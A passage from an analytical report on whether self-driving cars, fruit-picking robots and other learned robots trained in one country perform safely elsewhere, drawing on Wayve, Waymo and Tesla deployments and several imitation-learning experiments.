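### Five hundred cities

In 2025, Wayve drove one version of its system in more than 500 cities across Europe, North America and Japan. Wayve (2026) calls this zero-shot driving because it did no fine-tuning for any particular city, although the system already had data from many of them. It had no earlier data from 219 of the cities, less than 10 kilometres of driving from each of another 260, and less than 100 kilometres from each of a further 81.

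Even the 219 cities tested Wayve's system more on new streets than on new customs. The training data came from over 70 countries, so a town without recordings may lie in a country with plenty. A German town that Wayve has never visited has the same traffic code, and probably many of the same customs, as Stuttgart, where the company's own fleet gathers data. To show how the system handles new customs, Wayve would have to report its results for countries missing from the training data.

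The count of cities can also mislead. Wayve's *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) names Chiyoda among the places on the route, but Chiyoda is a ward in central Tokyo, where Wayve's fleet was already collecting data.

The first 90 cities took 90 days and over 10,000 hours of driving, half of it in dense urban areas. A person supervised the car throughout. In its written account, Wayve does not say how often the supervisors took over, why they did so, or how many crashes there were. One takeover an hour would mean about 10,000 takeovers in total, while one every 100 hours would mean about 100. Either rate is compatible with a car that "drove in 90 cities", but only the lower one would suggest that the car was anywhere near ready to drive alone.

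Wayve published its count of 500 cities while announcing a $1.2 billion investment, and it sells the system to carmakers on the promise that it needs no engineering for each location. The figures may still be accurate, but they come from the company, and outsiders can't check them without the underlying records.

### Waymo's drivers in Tokyo and London

According to Waymo (2026), drivers from the taxi company Nihon Kotsu have driven its cars in Tokyo since April 2025, on wide main roads and narrow local streets, to collect the data needed to adapt its self-driving system. By March 2026, the cars were driving themselves with Nihon Kotsu crew behind the wheel.

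By January 2026, people had spent two months driving Waymo's cars by hand in London, and the fleet there had 24 cars, according to Eastern Eye's *Waymo fleet trains on London's unique streets ahead of driverless taxi rollout*. Ben Loewenstein, Waymo's head of policy for Britain and the EU, gave zebra crossings as an example of what the cars had to learn. These crossings have flashing yellow lights on striped poles and typically no traffic signals. Drivers and pedestrians often rely on eye contact instead.

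Human driving shows the system when Londoners slow down at a zebra crossing and how close they come before stopping, but it doesn't directly show the eye contact beforehand. Saswat Panigrahi, Waymo's chief product officer, has claimed that the system detects tiny movements that indicate a pedestrian is about to cross. That would help the car predict what the pedestrian will do, but the pedestrian also wants to know what the car will do, and there is no driver to look at. The crossing's flashing lights could also cause causal confusion, where a policy learns to brake for the lights instead of the people.

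Pedestrians in London also cross away from marked crossings. Jaywalking is legal there, as Chan noted for the Associated Press. A system that has driven mostly in American cities may therefore encounter people in the road more often in London, because of differences in law, custom or both.

Waymo's public accounts don't make clear how much the system copies these local drivers. The company could use their recordings as demonstrations, or mainly to map the streets and check that its software recognises local signs. If the system copies them, the choice of drivers matters. Taxi drivers in Tokyo know the streets well, but they may drive differently from other residents, especially in a car that records them. In London, Waymo used cars with the steering wheel on the left, so the driver sat next to the kerb. That could affect where in the lane they drove and how they judged oncoming traffic.

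Neither London nor Tokyo had a public Waymo service by mid-November 2026. Waymo had hoped to open in London by September. In October, it aimed to open in London by the end of the year and in Tokyo in 2027, pending approval, according to CNA's *Waymo to launch autonomous ride-hailing in Madrid next year* (2026). By mid-November, its London cars still had safety drivers, and it lacked both a national permit for driverless service and operating guidelines from Transport for London, the city's transport authority. Auto Express' *Waymo takes autonomous taxis off US motorways* (2026) reports that the London service is not expected before 2027.

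The clearest reported problem in London involved navigation. LBC's *Transport Secretary discusses London trials of self-driving Waymo cars amid California ban* links to another LBC story about a Waymo car that woke residents of a street at 4 a.m. after taking a dead-end route three times in a week. A faulty map or route planner would explain this better than a driving habit learned in America would.

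Waymo's more serious failures happened in the United States. On 5 November 2026, three of its cars drove into a construction zone in California, and six days later the state banned the company's driverless cars from its freeways. Waymo had already recalled 3,900 cars in June over software that could let them enter closed construction zones. If a Waymo car drives into roadworks in London, observers should compare the incident with the company's American record before blaming the move. Waymo's cars will encounter roadworks often there. Kaity Fischer, Wayve's head of business development, told AFP that London has 20 times as much road construction as San Francisco.

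### Safety drivers in London

Wayve's cars have carried paying Uber passengers in London since 3 September 2026. The system learned to drive there, so the service shows what goes wrong at home, not how the system performs abroad. Any test abroad needs those home results for comparison.

Kersley (2026), in *Why driverless taxis aren't coming to London this year*, reported a fleet of 12 cars at the launch, and CBS News' *Uber robotaxis hit London's streets, but with humans still behind the wheel* (2026) reported 15 two days later. Each car has a licensed driver in the front seat, ready to take over.

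Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, attributes the driver's presence to the kind of licence the companies chose. Transport for London licensed the cars as private hire vehicles, like ordinary minicabs, so a licensed driver has to stay in the seat and is legally responsible for the journey. Since May, a separate national permit scheme has allowed trials without a driver, but no operator had completed even its first stage in London when the service opened. The driver's presence is therefore little evidence of how well the car drives. It also hides failures, because a good safety driver steps in before a mistake becomes an accident.

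In one failure that became public, a Wayve car in Whitehall stopped behind a car parked in the middle of the road, apparently mistaking it for the end of a queue. The safety driver had to steer around it. Autocar first reported the incident, and UA.News then retold it. Infostart's *Ellepték az önvezető taxik Londont* (2026) attributes the story to a single passenger's account.

The car was in its home country, so this can't be an imported habit. If it had happened in Tokyo, someone might well have attributed it to British queuing habits. The car may have failed to recognise that the other car was empty, which could happen in any country.

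### Would a cautious car wait until Christmas?

Steve McNamara, head of London's taxi association, told AFP in June 2026 that self-driving cars tend to wait until the road is completely clear before pulling out. In parts of London, he said, such a car "would be sitting there until Christmas Day". This failure would depend on local driving customs. McNamara represents drivers who would lose business to robotaxis, but his argument is worth examining because a little extra caution can cause a very long wait.

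Suppose vehicles pass a side road at random, at an average rate of q per second, and the car needs a gap of g seconds. If nobody lets it in, its average wait is

(e^(qg) − 1) / q − g

With one vehicle every three seconds, q is 1/3. A car that accepts a gap of 5 seconds then waits about 8 seconds on average. A car that needs a 10-second gap waits 71 seconds, and one that needs 15 seconds waits about seven minutes. Tripling the gap therefore makes the wait more than 50 times as long. A car whose policy was learned on quieter roads, where long gaps are common and drivers have no reason to accept short ones, could get stuck.

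McNamara's prediction leaves out drivers who slow down to let the car in. If one driver in 20 does this, the car waits for 20 vehicles on average, even if no gap ever opens. In this example, that takes a minute at most times. But the car must recognise the offer and accept it. A policy learned in a place where drivers rarely make such offers might treat the slowing vehicle as an unexplained hazard and stay put.

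The reported behaviour in London does little to settle the question. The car in Whitehall waited until a human intervened because it had misjudged a parked car, not because it was too cautious about a gap. AFP reported that a Wayve car responded smoothly and braked where necessary, which is encouraging but covers a single ride. Wayve's system also learned from London drivers, so it has had the chance to copy the gaps they accept. The prediction is a greater concern for Waymo, whose experience is mainly American. Observers could test it by timing how long human drivers and robotaxis wait at the same side roads during the same hours, and counting how often a safety driver took over to pull out.

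### Recordings that cannot leave the country

Companies usually adapt self-driving cars to a new country with recordings made there, but they can't always send those recordings to their home country. Chinese rules in force since October 2021 require companies to store important vehicle data in China and pass a government security assessment before exporting it. This data includes street video that shows faces or number plates.

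These limits affected the American carmaker Tesla. Elon Musk, its chief executive, told investors in January 2025 that China barred the company from taking training video out of the country and that the US government barred it from training its system in China. Tesla therefore used publicly available internet video of Chinese streets and simulation. Musk said bus lanes were particularly difficult because drivers are allowed to use some of them only at certain hours.

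Internet video can show what a Chinese bus lane looks like, but it is a weaker substitute for driving demonstrations than for pictures of signs and markings. It usually lacks the steering and braking data that a car records, and it may show too little of the surrounding traffic to explain why a driver moved over.

Tesla released its assistance system for Chinese city streets in February 2025, with the driver still responsible for supervising it. Owners soon reported traffic violations, including driving in bus and bicycle lanes and running red lights. Most of these look like failures to read local markings or obey local law, but the cars could have learned to enter bicycle lanes in America, since California requires drivers to move into a bicycle lane before turning right across it. In that case, they would have brought over a legal practice rather than an informal custom. They could equally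 have mistaken the bicycle lanes for turning lanes, and the owners' reports don't show which happened.

Wayve partly addresses the problem of scattered data by combining recordings from its own fleets in London, the San Francisco Bay Area, Stuttgart and Tokyo with small contributions from carmakers and other fleets. The company calls this federated learning. That term often means training in which the recordings stay with whoever collected them, as Zhu and colleagues tried with AnyD, but Wayve does not specify whether its partners' recordings stay with them.

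### Chinese robotaxis in Europe and the Gulf

Chinese companies are also taking their cars abroad, though news reports cover permits and partners more than adaptation. In August 2026, Uber announced a robotaxi service in Zagreb that uses Pony.ai's technology, initially with safety drivers. The trade magazine *ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International* reported on 11 September that driverless trials had begun there. Spain's traffic agency issued its first national permits for testing autonomous vehicles in September to WeRide and Uber, which expected to open a commercial service in Madrid by the end of the year. Chinese operators have also been expanding into Dubai, Abu Dhabi and Saudi Arabia.

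These reports don't give the amount of local driving data the systems learned from, so Pony.ai's progress to driverless trials in Zagreb could be due to good transfer, a large amount of Croatian data or a carefully chosen set of roads. Traffic drives on the right in all of these places, as in mainland China, so the companies avoid the change of sides that Wayve faced in America.

Baidu, another Chinese operator, will have to make that change in London, where it plans a service with the ride-hailing company Lyft. In June 2026, Lyft expected testing to begin within weeks and the service to open later in the year. By September, the two companies were still preparing to launch.

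## Would a farm robot trained in one country work safely and well in another?

In seven recent experiments, researchers in the United States, China and Japan taught robots to pick fruit, prune trees or trim vegetables. Six of the seven used human demonstrations, but none tested the robot in a second country. Several tested smaller changes, such as a different fruit colour or tree shape, and in some of these the success rate fell sharply. These results give some idea of how foreign crops and growing methods would affect a robot, but conclusions about local picking standards, working habits and the safety of farm workers rest on reasoning alone.

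### Testing a robot a few rows away

The survey *Leveraging imitation learning in agricultural robotics* selected 59 articles from a search covering 1985 to 2024 and lists the variability of farm environments among the main challenges. It excluded conference papers and anything not in English, so it could easily have missed trials reported only in Chinese, Japanese or Spanish.

Kim, Silwal and Kantor (2024), in *Autonomous Robotic Pepper Harvesting*, point out that earlier projects on mushrooms, tea and apples tested their robots in controlled laboratory settings. They took their own robot to an outdoor research field at Iowa State University. Over two days, they recorded 300 demonstrations with handheld shears that cut a pepper's stalk and hold the fruit by it. A camera on the shears filmed each cut. They used half of the available rows for demonstrations and kept the other half for testing.

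In the tests, a person drove the robot to each plant and used a joystick to bring a pepper into the camera's view. The learned policy then took over, and the robot cut the stalk and held on to the pepper in 64 of 221 trials, or 29%. The rate was 43% for peppers with upright stalks and few leaves in the way, and 7% for the most difficult ones.

That 29% comes from the same field where people gave the demonstrations, so if the robot did equally badly in another country, the move would not be to blame. A developer could be fairly confident that performance had dropped only if a second test of the same size gave a result of about 20% or lower.

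The way growers prepare their plants can greatly affect how well a robot harvests. Kim and colleagues cite earlier greenhouse robots that researchers tested both on untouched plants and on plants they had pruned or rearranged to make the peppers easier to reach. One robot harvested 18% of the peppers on untouched plants and 49% on prepared ones, and another harvested 4% and 29%. A robot could therefore do much better or worse abroad simply because local growers prune differently.

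Kim and colleagues also describe a habit that the robot learned from its demonstrators. People often had to squeeze the shears several times to cut a tough stalk, and the robot sometimes reopened its shears after the stalk was already cut, which dropped the pepper. This habit came from the stalks and the tool rather than from custom. In a country where growers plant a thin-stalked variety, one squeeze would usually be enough, and a policy that had learned to squeeze again would have more chances to drop the fruit.

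The most common failure was a missed cut. The policy seemed to position the shears using the pepper's location instead of the stalk's, which resembles the reliance on misleading cues that de Haan and colleagues studied in driving. The pepper's location is a fair guide to the stalk's when the stalks are similar, but it would be less reliable for a foreign variety with longer or more curved stalks.

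### Fruit of another colour

A robot can fail when the colour of a crop and the objects around it change. In *Task-Relevant and Irrelevant Region-Aware Augmentation for Generalizable Vision-Based Imitation Learning*, Hattori, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) used a handheld gripper to record 40 demonstrations of picking up red artificial tomatoes. The policy trained on these demonstrations succeeded in all 20 trials with red tomatoes, but failed in all 20 trials with orange or yellow tomatoes and unfamiliar objects in the background.

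They then tried two remedies, separately and together. One recoloured the tomatoes in the training images, and the other covered everything outside the plant pot with random patterns so that the policy would learn to ignore it.

Wang, Yao and Jawed (2026), in *ObstaDiff*, ran a similar test with real robot movements in an indoor greenhouse in Los Angeles. They guided a robot arm by hand towards a purple pepper 90 times, then tested it on two green varieties. Their system uses a separate detector to label each part of the camera image as target, obstacle or background. The policy receives these labels and the distances, but no colours. Success meant touching the pepper safely, without cutting or picking it.

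| System | Colour used in the demonstrations | New colours |
|---|---|---|
| Tomatoes, ordinary policy | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Tomatoes, random backgrounds only | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Tomatoes, recoloured fruit only | 20 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Tomatoes, both remedies | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Peppers, ordinary diffusion policy | 11 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Peppers, ObstaDiff | 15 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

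Colour was the main obstacle in the tomato test, because random backgrounds alone didn't help and recoloured fruit alone restored most of the performance. However, the recoloured tomatoes were orange or yellow-green, so some of the test colours were no longer new to the policy.

The pepper results are more encouraging. The ordinary diffusion policy received colour images and still did about as well on green peppers as on purple ones. One likely reason is that every system in that experiment used the same detector to judge when the arm was close enough, then replayed a recorded movement to finish the task, so the policy did not have to control the final step. Wang, Yao and Jawed had trained the detector further on only about 80 labelled greenhouse images. A developer moving to a country with different varieties should first check whether the fruit detector still works, since labelling new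 images takes far less effort than recording new demonstrations.

*Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning for Fruit Harvesting* (2025) avoids demonstrations altogether, partly because farms vary and a policy might not work outside the place where people recorded the demonstrations. Another reason is the time it takes to collect them in the field.

### Easier fruit can be harder for a robot

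A robot may have problems on a farm abroad even if the crop there looks easier to harvest. For *Learning to Pick*, Fei, Lu and colleagues (2025) recorded 511 remote-controlled demonstrations of picking artificial strawberries from clusters of two or three. They tested ACT, a standard method that predicts short sequences of actions, and their own versions of it, which put more weight on getting the gripper to the right place. Across six arrangements of fruit, ACT succeeded in 35% of trials and their best version in 72%.

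One of the six arrangements was a single strawberry with nothing in the way. Fei and colleagues recorded no demonstrations of it because they expected it to be trivial. The standard policy picked it in 1 of 10 trials, and the best version did so in 7. A robot trained on demonstrations from farms where strawberries grow in dense clusters could therefore struggle on a farm where growers thin them out, even though a human picker would find the work easier there.

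Artificial fruit also makes the results look better than they would be on a farm. When Fei and colleagues tried their policies on real strawberry clusters, they reported several successful picks but called the success rate limited and gave no figure. Switching from rubber fruit to real fruit within one country caused most of the trouble that people might expect from moving a robot abroad.

*HarvestPoint-ACT* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger gap between reaching a fruit and picking it. The team recorded 100 remote-controlled demonstrations in Fujian on an artificial tree with oranges held on by magnets. Four ordinary learned policies reached the fruit in 76% to 84% of attempts but never picked one, because the gripper always closed too early. The team's own system, which also received the position of the point to grip, succeeded in 22 of 25 attempts.

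The ordinary policies had no depth information, so they couldn't judge how far away the orange was. Their complete failure is therefore weak evidence against imitation learning in general. The time limits are also unclear. Hu and colleagues write that an attempt ended after 10 seconds, yet their system's successful attempts averaged 21.5 seconds.

Their design makes a robot easier to adapt to another country. People marked the gripping point by hand in 693 images, choosing a place where the gripper could close without catching the stalk or branch. If growers elsewhere want the fruit held differently, a developer can mark new points and retrain the part of the system that finds them. If a robot learns its grip only from demonstrations, someone has to record new demonstrations of the task.

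### How growers shape their trees

Even apart from local custom, pruning can differ greatly from one orchard to another. In *Visuomotor Robotic Pruning in Planar Orchards Using Hybrid Reinforcement Learning*, Jain, Grimm and Lee (2026) tested a pruning robot on two kinds of American orchard. In one, apple trees lean at 15 degrees to form a V, and growers tie the branches along horizontal wires about 45 centimetres apart. In the other, cherry trees have a horizontal trunk with upright shoots roughly every 15 centimetres. Each winter, workers in both orchards cut away surplus side growth.

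The robot reached the chosen cutting point in 10 of 14 trials on the apple trees and 5 of 14 on the cherry trees. Jain and colleagues attribute the difference to the cherry trees' steeper canopy, which didn't match their training assumptions. With so few trials, a gap at least this large would occur about one time in eight even if the robot were equally good at both. The researchers had also selected points that the arm could reach fairly safely. On a more varied set in the laboratory, the robot reached 7 of 15.

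This robot's demonstrations came from motion-planning software in a simulator, so it can't have learned any human pruner's habits. Both orchards were in the United States. If a robot trained on leaning apple trees does badly in a foreign orchard, its developers should therefore check the shape of the trees before looking for cultural differences.

Most of the differences in tree shape have practical causes:

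- **Species and variety.** Apples and cherries bear fruit on different parts of the tree, and growers train each to expose those parts.
- **Wages.** Jain and colleagues put pruning at up to 25% of annual labour costs in dense American apple orchards, and the flat tree shapes save labour. Where workers earn less, growers have less reason to pay for posts and wires.
- **Tools.** A flat wall of branches suits a machine that moves along the row, while a round, free-standing tree suits a person with a ladder.

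Custom may still influence how many shoots a pruner leaves, or which of two equally good shoots they keep. Jain and colleagues' robot makes neither decision, because it receives the cutting point as an input. In another country, its pruning would reflect the habits of whoever chose the points. If a local grower chose them, the robot would prune in the local way without having learned it.

Developers may also be able to practise on foreign tree shapes without visiting the orchards. Jain and colleagues generated their training trees from written rules. In the apple system, for example, each free wire receives one branch on either side of the trunk, and the program removes side branches that it hasn't tied down. The program also has to work out how a branch curves when a grower bends its tip to a wire. It treats the branch as a beam fixed at one end, for which the standard formula is

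y(x) = P x² (3L − x) / (6EI)

Here y is how far the branch has moved at a distance x from the trunk, L is its length, P is the force at the tip, E is the stiffness of the wood, and I depends on the branch's thickness. If the tip has to move a distance δ to reach the wire, the force must be P = 3δEI / L³. Putting this into the first formula gives

y(x) = δ x² (3L − x) / (2L³)

The terms E and I cancel out, so halfway along the branch, y is always about 31% of δ, whatever the wood. A developer could therefore simulate a foreign training system from the positions of its wires and its tying rules, without measuring local branches. NOMAD similarly used Singapore's map in place of Singaporean drivers. But the formula assumes a uniform branch, and Jain and colleagues haven't formally checked whether their simulated trees statistically match real orchards.

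### Whether a strawberry keeps its stalk

Two of the projects pick strawberries differently. In China, Fei and colleagues' demonstrators gripped the stalk and separated the fruit from the plant above the berry, copying harvesting robots, which cut the stalk and leave a piece attached to the fruit. In Florida, Rai, Lee and colleagues aimed for a twist and a pull that would break the stalk at its natural separation point (*Pedicel-Targeted Strawberry Harvesting via Imitation Learning on a Low-Cost Teleoperated Robotic Arm*, 2026).

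Both projects hold the stalk because strawberries bruise easily. Rai and colleagues note that bruises lower the fruit's market value, so this part of the technique comes from the market. Equipment can explain much of the rest. Rai and colleagues say a cutting tool would need to be accurate to less than a millimetre to clip a stalk without touching the berry or its green cap. The stalk is only 1.3 to 3 millimetres thick. Fei and colleagues had in mind strawberries on raised platforms, where the fruit hangs down and its stalk is easier to reach.

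Nothing in either project suggests that custom determined the choice. The projects also show only what two engineering teams did, which may differ from what growers in China and Florida do. As with drivers, researchers trying to isolate the effect of custom would need to compare matched groups, in this case pickers in both countries who harvest the same variety with the same tools for buyers with the same requirements.

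A robot moved between these systems would need new instructions whatever the cause. If a packing station requires berries without stalks, a robot that leaves them on creates extra work, and the stiff ends may damage neighbouring fruit in the box. A developer can ask what the buyer wants, then fit the right tool.

Recording the local technique may be harder. Rai and colleagues collected about 130 demonstrations by remote control, each lasting 19 to 42 seconds. Their robot arm lacked a gripper that could detach the fruit, so the operators only simulated the final contact. The trained robot reproduced the approach to the plant but did not reliably detach the fruit, and Rai and colleagues give no success rate. If a local picker has a particular way of twisting the stalk, demonstrations like these would not capture it.

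*Strawberry Robotic Operation Interface* (2025) describes a handheld device that people can use to demonstrate how they pick strawberries hidden among leaves and other fruit. A developer could lend such devices to pickers in the target country, but recording in the field remains difficult and has to happen during the harvest. Florida's strawberry season typically runs from October to mid-March, so a team that arrived in April would have to wait until October to record local pickers.

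### How ripe is ripe enough?

The most expensive mistake may be to pick the right fruit at the wrong time. In an invented example, a robot has learned to pick fruit for export once it is at least 70% red, because it has to survive a long journey. The robot then goes to growers who sell locally and want at least 90%. Suppose the fruit on their plants is spread evenly between 50% and 100% red. The robot picks everything from 70% to 100%, a range of 30 points, and the first 20 of those points are too early:

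(90 − 70) / (100 − 70) = 2/3

Two thirds of what the robot picks is therefore unripe by local standards, even though its movements are perfect. It would still score 100% on a test that counted only successful picks.

The result gets worse after the first day. Suppose the fruit reddens by 5 percentage points a day and the robot returns every two days. It has already removed everything above 70%, so the reddest fruit it finds on its next visit is at 80%. From then on, it picks all its fruit too early, because none stays on the plant for the four days needed to go from 70% to 90%.

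Moving a robot the other way, to an export farm, does less damage at first. A robot that has learned to wait for 90% would pick a fifth of the fruit where the grower wants three fifths picked. The fruit it misses stays on the plant, so workers can still pick it, but it may be too soft to travel if they come too late.

The thresholds in this example differ because some fruit has a longer journey to market. Variety can also matter, since some fruit tastes ripe before it is fully red. Custom would explain the difference only if growers with the same variety and the same kind of buyer still picked at different stages. An algorithm that infers goals from the export pickers' behaviour could not tell these reasons apart, which is again the problem of ambiguous goals.

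The robots in the experiments may not have learned any such threshold. Each demonstration in Hu and colleagues' study shows one attempt to pick one orange. Kim and colleagues' demonstrators started with the chosen pepper in view, and Fei and colleagues' demonstrators started each recording facing a ripe strawberry. Recordings like these show people picking fruit but never looking at a fruit and leaving it for later. Fei and colleagues also used red rubber strawberries for ripe fruit and white ones for unripe fruit, so their data includes no partly ripe fruit. A policy that picks at 60% red and one that picks only at 95% would match those demonstrations equally well.

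Recolouring the training images helped Hattori and colleagues' robot, but it could make this problem worse. The policy learned to pick up a tomato whether it was red, orange or yellow-green. That is useful if a foreign variety is yellow when ripe, but on a farm that grows red tomatoes, a yellow-green one is probably unripe. Before using this method, a developer has to know which colour differences come from variety and which come from ripeness.

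A simpler solution is to keep the choice of fruit outside the learned policy. Hu and colleagues' system ranks the visible oranges with a written formula:

J = w₁ (1 − φ) − w₂ d

Here φ is the share of the orange's outline that has leaves, branches or other fruit next to it, d is the distance the arm has to travel, and the weights w₁ and w₂ set how much each counts. The robot attempts the orange with the highest score, then looks again and recalculates. The formula doesn't include ripeness, but a developer could add a rule that excludes fruit below a chosen percentage of red. Raising that threshold from 70% to 90% would then take one edit and no new demonstrations. The camera would still have to measure redness reliably in local light, and it sees only one side of the fruit.

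Some judgements of quality are harder to write down. Hattori and colleagues also trained a robot to find the most damaged leaf on a real lettuce and place its gripper at the base, ready to remove it. They used 23 demonstrations and tested the robot on different lettuces. The ordinary policy chose the right leaf in 7 of 15 trials, and the version with both image remedies did so in 12. The robot only had to find the worst leaf, not decide whether it was bad enough to remove. That decision depends on what buyers accept. If a robot learned it from workers who supply a demanding supermarket, it would probably throw away leaves that customers elsewhere would eat.

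### People between the rows

None of the seven experiments was designed to test how a robot behaves among farm workers, so they can't show whether it would be safe around them, either in the country where it was trained or in another. Their designs do give reason for concern, because all seven robots used cameras mounted on the arm or gripper to view the crop, and these could easily miss a person who walks up beside the robot's base or reaches in from behind.

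Some methods that help a robot adapt to new farms could also teach it to disregard people. Hattori and colleagues replaced the background with random patterns so that their policy would rely only on the crop. A co-worker's hand would count as background. ObstaDiff likewise treats as background anything that its detector does not recognise as the target or an obstacle. The obstacles were plants, so the detector might not recognise a hand, although the hand would still appear in the distance measurements. Once the arm is close to the pepper, ObstaDiff replays a recorded movement, so the learned policy cannot respond to someone reaching in.

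Slow reactions add to the risk. Hu and colleagues' policy runs at 12 steps per second and carries out 50 steps before using a new image. If each step takes a twelfth of a second, the arm moves for about four seconds without responding to changes around it. That may be acceptable around an artificial tree, but a picker can reach across the row in less than one second. A robot that works near people therefore needs a separate system that detects them and stops the arm regardless of what the learned policy is doing, even if machinery law doesn't require one.

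A mobile robot could also learn habits from how workers and machines share a row. The examples below are illustrations and don't describe particular countries.

| Where people gave the demonstrations | What the robot could learn | What could go wrong elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Pickers step out of the row when a cart approaches | Keep moving towards people | Pickers who expect carts to stop stay where they are |
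| Carts wait until a picker has finished the plant | Stop behind people and wait | The robot blocks a row where pickers expect carts to squeeze past |
| Machines enter only empty rows | Nothing about people | The robot has no learned response when a person appears |
| Adult employees are the only people in the field | How trained adults move around machines | Children, visitors or animals behave in ways the recordings never showed |

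The habit in the first row is the most dangerous because it works well as long as everyone shares it. Suppose a cart travels at 1 metre per second. Pickers at home always step aside early, so its demonstrators rarely had to brake, and did so only when someone was still in the way at 1 metre. The cart travels 0.5 metres during its half-second reaction time. On dry ground, it brakes at 1 metre per second squared and stops in the remaining 0.5 metres, just in time. On wet soil, it brakes at only 0.7 metres per second squared and hits the person at about 0.55 metres per second. At home, such a collision could take years to happen, but in a country where pickers expect the cart to stop, it could happen in the first week.

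Stepping aside isn't necessarily a custom either. Pickers who earn by the kilo lose money whenever they move out of the way, so they may stay put where hourly workers wouldn't. An employer may have a written rule that machines go first. Space also matters. The aisles in Kim and colleagues' pepper field were about a metre wide, so a robot 70 centimetres wide would force a person out of the row. In a wider row, the same person might keep working while the robot passed.

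A robot that stopped for everybody would avoid most collisions, but how often it stopped would depend on how the farm organises its workers. Rai and colleagues report that Florida strawberry farms need an average of 110 workers per 100 acres at peak season. If those workers were spread evenly, a robot that stopped whenever someone was within 3 metres would be stationary less than 1% of the time. If 20 of them worked as a crew in a 50 by 20 metre area, with the robot among them, it would be stationary about 43% of the time. A grower who uses crews might switch the safety stop off to get the harvest in.

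## Do robots in homes, factories and public places pick up their teachers' habits?

People in different countries steer a robot differently, so a policy trained on their recordings could inherit the difference. Film from workers' head-mounted cameras can also pass on habits, such as the order in which they do things and where they put objects, but it loses most of their finger movements. The experiments described below don't prove either, because some compare countries but don't train a robot to copy anyone, and others train robots on film of people but don't compare countries.

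### Keeping one's distance by remote control

A telepresence robot is a screen and camera on wheels that someone steers remotely to attend a meeting or visit a relative. *My Telepresence, My Culture?* (2018) describes an online experiment in which 774 people in the United States and India played the operator in a simulation. The distance they kept from other people differed between the two countries, in line with earlier research on how close people stand to each other in person.

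This is the most direct evidence that a person's habit can pass through a robot. Both groups steered in a simulation, so the size of local rooms and the handling of a particular robot can't explain the difference. But it might be explained by video game experience, which may make people steer more boldly, or by small screens, which make distances harder to judge. The participants also couldn't bump into real people.

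The difference may be small. The study's abstract gives no distances, and a sample this large can reveal differences too small to notice in a corridor. A study with 387 people in each country has about a four-in-five chance of detecting a gap of one fifth of a standard deviation. If the standard deviation of operators' distances were 30 centimetres, that gap would be 6 centimetres.

The experiment measured operators and did not involve a learned policy, but behaviour cloning would copy the distance they keep along with everything else. In an invented example, operators in one country pass people at 120 centimetres and operators in another at 90. A robot 50 centimetres wide, trained in one of these countries, meets a person who takes up 50 centimetres against the wall of a corridor 2 metres wide, so it can leave a gap of at most 1 metre. A robot that learned to keep 90 centimetres gets past,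 while one that learned 120 waits until the person moves. If the 120-centimetre distance was learned in wide corridors, it could reflect the buildings rather than the operators' customs.

Whether the distance a robot copies from its teachers bothers people depends on what they expect. *Cultural differences in how an engagement-seeking robot should approach a group of people* (Joosse, Poppe and colleagues, 2014) reports a survey of 181 people in China, the United States and Argentina. Participants preferred a robot that stayed out of people's intimate space, as they would expect of a human. Chinese participants considered a shorter distance appropriate than Americans did, while Argentinian ratings resembled the American ones. The survey was online, so it measured opinions, and people may react differently to a robot that physically approaches them.

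### Robotic pets in Seoul and the Midwest

A learned model can fail abroad for reasons that have little to do with local customs. *Comparison of In-home Robotic Companion Pet Use in South Korea and the United States* (Bennett, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a study of ten people aged 20 to 35 who lived alone, five in the Seoul area and five in the American Midwest. Each received a robotic pet with a collar that recorded light, sound and motion roughly once a second for about three weeks. Several times a day, a phone app prompted the owners to report what they were doing with the pet, such as stroking it, talking to it or watching television with it. One person in each country was excluded because of equipment failures. The other eight reported a total of 152 interactions, each covering 15 minutes.

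Bennett and colleagues used models that recognise each activity from the collar's data. Their study shows what happened when a system trained in one country's homes was tested on data from another's, though it doesn't test imitation learning, because the models don't copy anyone's behaviour. Models trained and tested on American data had an average accuracy of 75.4%. The same models averaged 51.1% on Korean data, and random guessing would give 50%. Training and testing on the pooled data gave 62.1%.

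On the Korean data, the models were most accurate at recognising stroking, at 63.9% (down from 94.3% on American data). Even that figure is misleading, because the model was no better than chance at ranking real cases of stroking above other cases, as would happen if it gave the same answer every time.

Differences between the homes may explain much of this. Average light readings were three times as high in Korea, and sound levels were lower. The collar detected motion 20% of the time in the United States and 1% of the time in Korea. Bennett and colleagues suggest that Korean homes are smaller, so people have less need to carry the pet around, though they say the exact reasons are unclear. The gap was much narrower in the owners' reports, where moving the pet made up 24% of reported activities in the United States and 17% in Korea.

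Korean participants also reported playing with the pet more often, at 17.8% of activities compared with 3.8%, and stroking it less. Bennett and colleagues think the two groups may simply have understood the words differently. The same problem could affect anyone who uses several languages to label film of people at work.

With only four people left in each country, the study can't separate the effect of a new country from the effect of new people either. Bennett and colleagues describe ordinary five-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into five parts and tests on each in turn. Unless they kept each person's data in one part, the American models were trained and tested on the same people, while everyone in the Korean data was new. A model that had learned the lighting and noise of four American homes might fail just as badly in a fifth. Testing the models on Americans who weren't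 in the training data would show how much of the loss came from the change of country.

### Keeping pace with a robot

Some responses to robots may hardly differ between countries. In *Cultural differences in speed adaptation in human-robot interaction tasks*, Vannucci, Sciutti and colleagues (2019) seated people in Italy and Japan opposite iCub, a humanoid robot. An experimenter handed the participant and the robot a Lego block each at the same moment, and both dropped their blocks into a box. The robot moved at one of three speeds, the fastest more than 50% faster than the slowest, and nobody told the participants to keep up with it.

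Vannucci and colleagues found that Japanese and Italian participants both moved faster when the robot did, and that sharing one box with the robot made no detectable difference in either country. They had expected the Japanese participants to imitate the robot's speed more, because earlier work had found greater acceptance of robots in Japan. They had also expected sharing a box to affect the Japanese group more than the Italian one.

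The analysis covered only 15 Italians and 8 Japanese. A simple comparison of groups that small has a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.3 standard deviations. The result is therefore evidence against a very large cultural difference, but only weak evidence about a moderate one.

A robot can learn its pace from its teachers, so if people everywhere adjust to a robot's speed, a slow habit recorded in one factory could slow down workers in another country. The experiment doesn't show whether a robot that works faster than people would make them hurry, because the participants were faster than the robot at all three of its speeds.

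### Who is in the training film?

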